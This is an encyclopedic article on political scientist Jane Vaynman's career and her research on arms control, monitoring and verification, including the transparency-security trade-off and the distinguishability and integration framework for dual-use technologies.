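# Jane Vaynman: career, research on arms control and verification, and its application to AI governance

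## Who is Jane Vaynman, and how did her career run?

Jane Vaynman is an American political scientist who studies arms control, agreements between states to limit the possession, development or use of weapons. She is an assistant professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), a graduate school in Washington. From 2022 to 2024 she advised the US State Department. Her research is mostly about why adversaries sometimes agree to restrain their arms, and how much inspection they then allow.

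Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe have explained why arms control agreements are rare. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval inside a rival state can make them possible. Her work with Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, covers technologies with both civilian and military uses and includes a proposal for governing military AI.

Vaynman now works at SAIS, though some reference pages, including the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' undated profile *Jane Vaynman*, still place her at her previous employer, Temple University in Philadelphia. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the announcement by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) of her October 6, 2026 seminar, gives her SAIS title, as does her book, which Cambridge University Press published in February 2026. Neither gives a date for the move. A notice on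 her Temple page listed her as on leave while she served at the State Department, so she most likely changed employers after leaving government in 2024, and she had certainly done so by the time the book appeared.

### From Stanford to the doctorate

Vaynman earned her bachelor's degree in international relations at Stanford, with a minor in Russian, East European and Eurasian studies. In CISAC's honors seminar there, she studied under Scott Sagan, a political scientist who writes on nuclear strategy and the ethics of war. She recalls in *Enemies in Agreement* that he insisted research should investigate a puzzle. Her later work follows that rule, usually starting from an outcome that looks odd, such as two states forgoing a weapons limit that would have benefited both.

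Her first job after Stanford was at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where she contributed to books and reports on nuclear security. According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Jane Vaynman*, she also worked at two others, the Center for American Progress and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, though the profile has no dates for either. She spent 2006–07 as a Fulbright Fellow at the Carnegie Moscow Center, where she studied Russian policy on nonproliferation, the effort to stop weapons, especially nuclear ones, from spreading to more states. In 2008 she contributed to the foreign policy advisory group of Barack Obama's presidential campaign.

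She also blogged for Arms Control Wonk, a site that specialists in the field write and read. Its page *Jane Vaynman* lists 74 posts under her name between 2006 and 2013. The true figure is a little lower, since at least one is a guest post by Ariana Rowberry on the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. The posts' titles suggest quick commentary on news such as a US bomber that accidentally carried nuclear weapons, doubts about a Russian bomb test, and the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona as it looked on Google Earth.

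By then she was a doctoral student in Harvard's government department, supported by a Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowship for New Americans. In March 2011, three years before she finished her doctorate, she and Sagan edited a special issue of *The Nonproliferation Review* on foreign reactions to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which the Obama administration set out what American nuclear weapons were for and when it would refrain from using them. According to Vaynman's *Book Project*, they wrote both the introduction and a long conclusion on the lessons.

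Vaynman held a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, in the 2012–13 academic year. The Council's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship* lists three fellows for that year, including Andrew Coe, then a doctoral candidate in the same Harvard department. Coe uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to study war and arming, and Vaynman thanks him in her book for advice on her own models. Together they wrote "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" for the *Journal of Politics* in 2015 and "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" for the *American Political Science Review* in 2020.

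Vaynman received her PhD from Harvard in 2014. Her dissertation was titled *Enemies in Agreement: Domestic Politics, Uncertainty, and Cooperation between Adversaries* (Vaynman 2014). Her committee consisted of Sagan and two international relations scholars, Beth Simmons and Alastair Iain Johnston. The 2026 book grew out of the dissertation and keeps its main title.

### University posts and the State Department

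Vaynman's first university post was at George Washington University, where she was associate director of the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies at the Elliott School of International Affairs. Arms Control Wonk gives her academic rank there as "Research Instructor", while the Soros Fellowships and her Temple page give it as "Research Assistant Professor". A promotion would explain the difference, but none of these profiles dates the titles. The university also hosted a conference on her book manuscript, where Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Michael Horowitz and others criticized it in detail.

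In the same period, she and the historian Francis Gavin founded the Nuclear Studies Research Initiative, a network of historians and political scientists who work on nuclear weapons. The two disciplines had studied the same events with different sources and methods, and the founders also wanted younger scholars to meet policymakers. According to the initiative, the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, which Gavin then directed, created it in 2013 with the Nuclear Proliferation International History Project. The Strauss Center (2013) quoted Gavin but did not mention Vaynman in its report on the first conference, a three-day meeting outside Austin that October. The initiative and later biographies name both as co-founders.

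The initiative later moved to the Henry A. Kissinger Center at SAIS, which Gavin directs according to the European Leadership Network's *Francis J. Gavin*. So Vaynman had a working connection with SAIS well before she joined its faculty. She and Gavin have argued about nuclear diplomacy since she was a graduate student, and she concedes in her book that she may not have convinced him about arms control.

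The biographies don't give the year she joined Temple as an assistant professor of political science, but she was there by May 2021. That month, Perry World House (2021), the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs, named her its Lightning Scholar for 2021–22, a residency for junior academics finishing a book or other large project. The announcement mentions that she held the Stanton fellowship before joining Temple. That was in 2012–13, according to the Council's roster, and her doctorate and the George Washington post came between the fellowship and Temple.

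While at Temple, Vaynman published with her other two regular co-authors, Naomi Egel and Tristan Volpe. Egel is a political scientist who studies arms control and the international institutions that deal with weapons. She and Vaynman published "Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy" in the online magazine War on the Rocks in March 2021. Volpe works on nuclear technology and on coercion, the use of threats to change what another state does. His first piece with Vaynman listed on War on the Rocks' *Jane Vaynman* page is "Making Coercion Work Against Russia", published in March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2025, the magazine published a discussion of "Dual Use Deception", their research on technology and arms control.

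Between those two dates, from 2022 to 2024, Vaynman served as a senior advisor in the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. Little about her work there is public, and her biographies give only the bureau, her rank and the years. In the book's acknowledgments, she especially thanks the team in the bureau's Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence for helping her connect her academic work with policy, but she does not describe her duties. She adds that she had written the substance of the book before she took the post, and that its opinions are her own and not necessarily the government's. Nothing in these accounts links her government work to AI.

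Vaynman had probably worked at the State Department before becoming a senior advisor there. Perry World House listed the department among her past employers in 2021, a year before the advisorship began, and she writes of "opportunities", in the plural, to serve in the bureau. Neither source gives a date or title for the earlier work. The bureau has since merged with the department's nonproliferation bureau to form a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, according to Senate testimony by DiNanno (2026).

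### Arms control, monitoring and dual use

The two halves of that new bureau's name refer to different aims. In arms control, the parties limit weapons they have or could have themselves. One example was New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It expired in February 2026, and Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, point out that there are now no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. Arms control agreements of any sort are uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

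Nonproliferation aims to keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, these members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

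The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna and founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its method resembles an audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits. A shortfall may mean that some material has gone into a weapons program. The method's weakness is that it relies on what the state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear program. The IAEA then drew up a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

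Such an audit is necessary because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. Reaching reactor grade already takes well over half of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The same centrifuges can produce either, so an observer cannot tell from the centrifuges alone what their owner intends.

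States can monitor, or gather information about, another state's arms in two ways, and Iran, an NPT member without nuclear weapons, is an example of both. The first is to use their own intelligence, such as satellites, intercepted communications and spies. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant under a mountain near the city of Qom, which their intelligence services had been watching. The second is inspection by agreement. A satellite can photograph the tunnels into a mountain, but someone has to go in and take a sample to measure how far the centrifuges inside have enriched the uranium.

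Verification is the further step of using the results of monitoring to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015 barred it from enriching uranium beyond 3.67 percent or holding more than 300 kilograms of it. In July 2019 IAEA inspectors weighed the stockpile and found that it was over the limit. Weighing it was monitoring, and comparing the result with the 300-kilogram limit was verification, which in this case took only simple arithmetic. How to respond to the excess was a political dispute, because the United States had left the deal the year before and Iran argued that this freed it to exceed the limits.

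Inspectors may also see more than they came for, and what they learn may help an enemy of the state that admitted them. Vaynman made this point about the Iran deal in an October 2017 article for the *Washington Post*. *Is the U.S. about to 'cheat' on the Iran nuclear deal?* (2017), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, excerpts the article; she was then on one of the Center's advisory boards. She wrote that states designing monitoring must trade transparency against safety. Violations can go unseen if inspectors have too little access, but too much access reveals the inspected state's defenses to its rival.

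## Why do rival states so rarely limit their arms, and when do they?

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of global output. States arm largely to get better terms from their rivals. In principle, two rivals could agree on the terms that an arms race would have given them and keep the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019, in print 2020), Coe and Vaynman ask why they almost never do. Scholars had long asked why states fight wars, which also destroy wealth that the two sides could have divided. Arming is more puzzling because nearly every state does it, while wars are rare.

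Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states rarely limit their arms because the access that lets a rival verify compliance can also help it attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off, and Vaynman had pointed out the same difficulty in the Iran deal. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse inspectors. With enough inspectors, any cheating would come to light at once, so neither side would have to trust the other.

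### The model

The model has two players. State B may arm, and state A wants to prevent it. They bargain over a set of disputed issues in rounds, each of which runs as follows:

1. A either acts against B, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues. The action could be an invasion, sanctions or a matching arms build-up.
2. B opens or closes itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
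3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms, at a cost and with a modest chance of success.
4. If the investment succeeds, both sides know at once. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is likelier to do so if B is open.

Monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. It can also make A stronger and B weaker if they come to blows.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds. Coe and Vaynman explain in the article's online appendix that B stays closed to protect whatever an inspector might see besides the arms program. B isn't hiding the program itself, since both sides know that B will arm if it can.

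Coe and Vaynman then ask when a "closed" deal could work, meaning one that A monitors only with its own intelligence. Let τ be the chance that A detects an investment, λ the chance that the investment succeeds, k its cost, and δ the weight that the states give to the next round relative to this one. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off B would be with the new arms than after A caught it trying to get them. A closed deal is possible if

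δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. Better detection raises the left side, so the inequality sets a minimum for τ.

If A's own intelligence falls short of that minimum, B can agree to an "open" deal and admit inspectors. There is then also a maximum, because the deal has to be worth more to A than attacking while B is exposed, and more to B than shutting the inspectors out and arming. No deal is possible when the minimum is higher than the maximum.

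Suppose, using invented numbers and a single round, that B gains 4 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 1 if A catches it. B expects no gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 80 percent, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Suppose also that the deal is worth 9 to A, and that every ten percentage points of detection require access that would be worth 1.5 to A in an attack. At 60 percent, attacking is worth as much to A as the deal, and above that it is worth more. A needs at least 80 percent, but B can safely allow only 60, so there is no deal. If a less revealing method of inspection cuts the 1.5 to 1, B can safely allow up to 90 percent, and a deal is possible at any level from 80 to 90.

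Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. A would see any cheating at once and respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by trying. This result depends on the strong assumption that both states know how an arms race or a war between them would turn out. If each state expects to win the race, they may see nothing to gain from a deal, however good the inspections are.

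The trade-off is more severe when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then need more access. It is also more severe when other secrets are nearby. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs. This helps explain why the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

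### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A closed deal, monitored only from outside Iraq, was impossible because American intelligence could not confirm the suspension that way. Iraq had hidden most of its biological program for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

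Inspections, however, threatened Saddam personally. The United States was helping his domestic enemies, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programs also ran his security, and the palaces inspectors wanted to search were his homes. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved such places. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

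Other scholars had argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that American-led investigators did establish this after the 2003 invasion, at modest cost. They also conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this goes further than their evidence. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so the United States might have invaded even after a clean inspection report, unless the weapons were its main reason for wanting him gone, as Coe and Vaynman assume.

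Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to check, because airliner factories could switch to bombers and conscription gave countries trained men they could recall. Inspections could have dealt with both problems, as Allied supervision of defeated Germany had shown. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had run, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn how weakly it had defended the Philippines. Of the three cases, this one offers the clearest comparison, because the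 same governments in the same years limited one kind of weapon but failed to limit others.

Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War attempts to cap missiles. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their arsenals, but the Soviets rejected inspections, and American officials privately disliked the idea of admitting Soviet inspectors. In 1972 the two sides signed SALT I without inspections, because by then the United States trusted its satellites to check compliance. The satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers.

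That detail is good evidence that monitoring shaped the agreement, but the comparison as a whole is weaker. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. American spy satellites had also been returning photographs since 1960, so the difference by 1972 was that the photographs were better and officials trusted them more.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was an open deal that banned the superpowers' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of these could move at night, out of sight of satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American weapons plants. Critics within the government called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because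 it would have opened even Kellogg's cereal factory to the Soviets.

The technical problem was that one Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The missiles had identical first stages but different-sized second stages. American engineers developed an X-ray device for the plant's exit that measured the second stage and revealed little else. The device worked like the change from 1.5 to 1 in the illustration. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorganization. In a 1986 Politburo meeting about inspections of conventional forces, the politicians outvoted the chief of the General Staff, who had objected that foreigners would "see all that shame".

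According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off arose in all three, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

They expect three things to ease the problem. Better sensors let states check more from outside. More open societies have fewer secrets to lose. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state had complied, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret. That trust is hard to get after the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

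### Other explanations

One rival explanation is that domestic hawks block treaties that doves would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that the two camps mostly disagree about how much cheating would be possible under a treaty. If inspections were harmless, a government could adopt whatever level of inspection satisfied its hawks. Another explanation is that states try to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. In the interwar records, Coe and Vaynman found that delegations could not agree on which weapons were which, and each tended to call the arms it relied on defensive.

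Some skeptics raise a more basic objection: they doubt that there is much to gain from arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that America's opponents arm mainly because they have hostile political goals, and that they use negotiations to gain an advantage. NIPP was not replying to Coe and Vaynman, whose model already allows for hostile goals, since a state that wants its rival's territory would still rather get its way while spending less on arms. The objection is stronger against their assumption that both sides agree on who would win an arms race. If a government expects to win and its rival disagrees, it has a reason to keep arming that no inspection method will remove.

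### Restricting other states

The superpowers found it easier to limit other countries' weapons than their own. Coe and Vaynman's "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015) treats the NPT as collusion among nuclear-armed states. A country with its own nuclear weapons is harder to coerce and depends less on a protector, so both superpowers lost influence whenever another country acquired them. But each also had a reason to cheat, as firms in a cartel do, by making exceptions for its allies. The collusion held only if each superpower restrained its own allies and could see that the other was doing the same.

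On this account, the treaty made that easier because its ban and inspections applied to both superpowers' allies alike. Countries that sought the bomb anyway risked pressure from both. In 1977, the Soviet Union alerted the United States to what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, and both pressed the South Africans to call off the test. The theory explains why the treaty is so lopsided, and it is consistent with lapses like American tolerance of Israel's arsenal, since cartels often fail to discipline their members' friends. The trade-off was mild for the superpowers here because the inspectors went mainly to other countries' civilian plants.

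### Political upheaval as an opening

States have signed arms control agreements in tense times as well as calm ones, yet many policymakers assume that even a feasible deal must wait for better relations. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) describe this as one of five mistaken assumptions. A shared interest in a deal is not enough, because the two sides may find no safe way to monitor it. Past cheating need not rule out new agreements. The Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while its large radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, a dispute the two sides settled only in 1989. Neither two-party nor many-party talks are always better. Egel and Vaynman also urge the United States to stop treating its missile defenses as untouchable and to consider unequal bargains, such as trading sanctions relief for limits on the other side's weapons.

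In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman proposes that political volatility explains when rivals agree to limit their arms. By volatility she means domestic change, such as a new leader or mass unrest, that might alter a state's foreign policy. Such change makes the state's rivals less sure of what they thought they knew about it. Political scientists usually treat this uncertainty as a cause of war. Vaynman argues that it also makes arms control more likely, in two ways that depend on what the rivals believed before.

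Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat on any agreement, so it won't sign one. Then the rival gets a new leader, and the estimate falls to, say, 60 percent. Cheating is still more likely than not, but cooperation is now worth the risk, provided that intrusive inspections limit the damage. Vaynman calls this path "risking". The other path, "hedging", starts from fairly good relations. Two states that trust each other's restraint may not bother with a treaty at all. When upheaval in one makes the other less confident, they write the arrangement down and add light monitoring, such as exchanges of information. On both paths, the new leader may turn out to be better or worse than the last, and that uncertainty alone is enough to change the other state's calculation.

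To test this, Vaynman compiled the Adversarial Agreements Dataset, which contains the roughly 225 agreements since 1713. They range from the Treaty of Versailles to the ban on biological weapons. According to the book's index, she measures volatility by changes of leader and cabinet, and by counts of demonstrations, riots and strikes. She uses statistical models to compare pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing, and to estimate whether a pair reaches an agreement and how much monitoring the agreement includes.

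The main result is that volatility makes an agreement more likely on average. But the dataset contains fewer than one agreement a year, while governments fall and protests break out somewhere every year. Most upheavals therefore lead to no arms control, and volatility is more useful for explaining when past agreements occurred than for predicting the next one.

The INF Treaty is her main case of risking. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met in his Miami hotel to settle the remaining issues in the draft, starting with verification. They were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in 1985, really meant to cooperate. The Soviets had their own doubts about Washington. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's midterm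 losses. The two sides signed the treaty in December 1987, with some of the most intrusive inspections either had ever accepted.

The hotel meeting supports Vaynman's claim that doubt persisted until late in the negotiations, but it is harder to show that the doubt produced the treaty. She considers other explanations, including American bargaining strength and Gorbachev's "new thinking" on foreign policy. The second is hard to dismiss because Gorbachev wanted to reduce the arms burden, so the treaty may have resulted more from his actual aims than from American uncertainty about them. The Soviet Union had also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984 without a similar breakthrough.

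The book applies the argument to three more cases. After changes of government in both countries, India and Pakistan hedged in the 1999 Lahore Declaration, agreeing to notify each other of missile tests. Egypt and Israel took a risk in their 1979 peace treaty, after food riots in Egypt and an election that brought a new party to power in Israel. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed the election of a new Iranian president in 2013.

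*Enemies in Agreement* adds uncertainty to the earlier model, which assumes that both states know each other's incentives. When states are unsure of those incentives, a deal that was already technically possible may become worth trying. The two explanations of the INF Treaty are compatible. Engineers made inspections safer, and political change gave both governments a reason to ask for them.

### After New START

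After New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia were free to deploy more than the 1,550 strategic warheads it had allowed each of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), Vaynman doubted that a larger American arsenal would help, because Russia and China would probably expand theirs too and leave the United States with the same problem. She valued the treaty partly because a formal commitment makes cheating matter. "I do not believe arms control is dead," she said, and she thought new nuclear agreements with Russia or China "very possible".

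Talks had not begun by the autumn. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's August report *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

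American demands also run into the trade-off. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, wants the next treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and has complained that New START left out the short-range ones, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Verifying such a treaty would require sending inspectors deep into military bases, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not small warheads inside a bunker.

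Vaynman's book implies that an opportunity for arms control is most likely to come from a change of leader or serious unrest in Washington, Moscow or Beijing. In her endorsement of the book for Cambridge University Press, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, similarly advises governments to look for opportunities in times of rapid change and mistrust. Such an opportunity may be brief, and Peskov expects any negotiation to be lengthy. The United States may also be short of negotiators. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that experienced negotiators used to train the next generation but no longer do.

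## Which technologies can arms control reach?

A change of leader may make a government willing to try an agreement, but its rival must still be able to monitor the weapons. That is harder when the technology is dual-use, yet every modern arms control agreement limits something with some civilian use. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why states have limited missiles but not cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which won the Robert O. Keohane Award of the journal *International Organization*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether states can agree to limit a technology depends on its distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

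### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical features.** A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, but a microbe grown for medical research can be identical to one grown for a weapon.
- **Development path.** The more steps the military and civilian versions share, the easier it is to develop one under cover of the other. A nuclear weapons program can look like a nuclear power program until its last stage.
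- **Deployment pattern.** Armies hide missiles or protect them against attack, while space agencies launch from well-known sites.
- **Speed of conversion.** If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes months, a rival has time to notice.

When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding what it is doing. Its rivals then need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to notice a violation, a difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe call the detection constraint.

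They judge how integrated a technology is by its range of uses and its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), since cheap technologies spread. High integration creates a disclosure constraint, meaning that inspections reveal secrets beyond the scope of the agreement. Suppose two states ban armed drones and send inspectors to each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might learn how the host builds its unarmed military drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how a commercial rival designs its power systems. Inspections of a technology with few uses reveal less, because that technology is usually separate from everything else.

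Rating each property as high or low gives four zones:

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Predicted agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Limits, with a wide choice of monitoring methods | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Narrow limits with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Limits checked by each side's own intelligence or by restricted inspections | Warships |
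| Dead zone | Low | High | Few or none | Cyber weapons |

Nuclear technology shows why low integration helps. Inspectors have to enter enrichment plants because nobody can tell from outside what the plants are for, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but the secrets they had in mind were all nuclear. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

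Warships present the opposite problem. Inspecting a shipyard might expose many other vessels, but spies can recognize a battleship without an inspection. For distinguishable weapons that are smaller or more mobile, states have allowed inspections but restricted where inspectors could go. The 1953 Korean armistice, for instance, let inspectors count incoming weapons only at designated ports of entry.

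Cyber weapons are hard to control through agreements because attackers and defenders use the same programs to find weak points in a network, and because governments and companies use such tools for many purposes. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia later repeatedly proposed one at the United Nations, but the United States opposed it.

### The data

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five technologies changed enough to need two entries each, which makes 29 episodes. Drones, for example, moved into the dead zone after 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone license and civilian models began to resemble military ones.

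For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study rating the technology's attributes. They then looked at whether states reached an agreement, how states monitored it, and whether negotiators worried about detection or disclosure. By their own coding, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral, and none contradicts it.

### Rockets and satellites

Rockets became easier to limit as their military and civilian versions diverged. Early space programs used modified military missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on an R-7 in 1957, and American astronauts first reached orbit on Atlas missiles. In 1962, US intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programs "used the same boosters and launching facilities".

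Under the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964, either side could have stockpiled space rockets and converted them into missiles later, so the American plan covered civilian rockets too. The Soviets rejected the plan, which would have required each side to declare the plants that made these rockets, announce every launch and let inspectors examine the rocket beforehand.

By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles looked different. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, and crews still prepared them for days on open launch pads. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the United States and the Soviet Union had moved many of them into hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the SALT talks.

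Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for that success. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves changed, and they cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that described separate Soviet boosters and launch sites for space missions. The two causes are hard to separate, because a silo helps identify a missile only if someone can see it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their online appendix that better satellites made the differences easier to observe.

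The 1964 freeze faced obstacles besides the similarity of the rockets. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles, as Coe and Vaynman had noted, and according to the appendix, American officials privately feared that inspections would reveal details of their own warheads. The theory, however, predicts only modest disclosure risks for rockets in this period.

Space technology moved in the other direction. Early satellites could do little, and their orbits and radio signals often revealed their purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials expected their own intelligence to detect any deployment large enough to matter. They also saw little reason for the Soviets to cheat, since missiles could deliver the same warheads more cheaply. The treaty is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, because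 neither side much wanted what it banned.

From the 1970s, as space stations came into use, civilian spacecraft could maneuver around other craft in more ways. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for services such as navigation and communications. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Further efforts failed in 1981–82 and 1987–89.

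In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration described both constraints. It argued that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites, and that inspecting American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secrets. But the administration was also publicly defending its policy, and it had reasons besides verification to avoid a ban. The United States was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985.

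The internal records from the Carter years are better evidence. In 1977, before the talks on anti-satellite weapons began, senior officials who wanted an agreement concluded that verifying one "would be extremely difficult". The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979 while those talks were stalled, so poor relations alone can't explain why they didn't reach an agreement on anti-satellite weapons.

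### The Biological Weapons Convention

Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in the dead zone, yet in 1972 states signed a convention that bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It is the only case they code as moderate support for their theory. They note that the convention has no verification measures and that the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and wrongly assumed the Soviets saw them the same way. Negotiators later tried to add inspections but failed, partly because biotechnology companies wanted to protect their research.

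A comparison with chemical weapons raises a further difficulty. Both technologies have low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, so these ratings alone can't explain why Vaynman and Volpe put only chemical technology in the detection-constraint zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have intrusive inspections, as the theory predicts for that zone. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was mature and heavily regulated, so it had fewer secrets to lose and governments could persuade it to accept inspectors. This is plausible, but they learned it by studying the negotiations whose outcome the zone is supposed to predict.

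The dates also weaken the case that the industry's secrets kept inspections out of the original convention, which was signed in 1972. According to the appendix, civilian uses of biotechnology multiplied after 1973, when scientists learned to modify living organisms genetically, and the first genetically engineered drug won American approval in 1982. The industry's secrets may well explain why later negotiators failed to add inspections. A better explanation for 1972, also in the appendix, is that the Soviet Union would have found on-site inspections unacceptable.

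### How much the count proves

Not all of the 23 strongly supportive episodes are correct predictions. In the detection-constraint zone, Vaynman and Volpe count both the success of nuclear inspections and the failure of the 1964 missile freeze as strong support, because the theory holds that states can sometimes overcome the constraint there. They also count motor vehicles as strong support in the dead zone. Their table records that states considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons, but for motor vehicles it records only that no agreement exists, which could mean that nobody wanted one.

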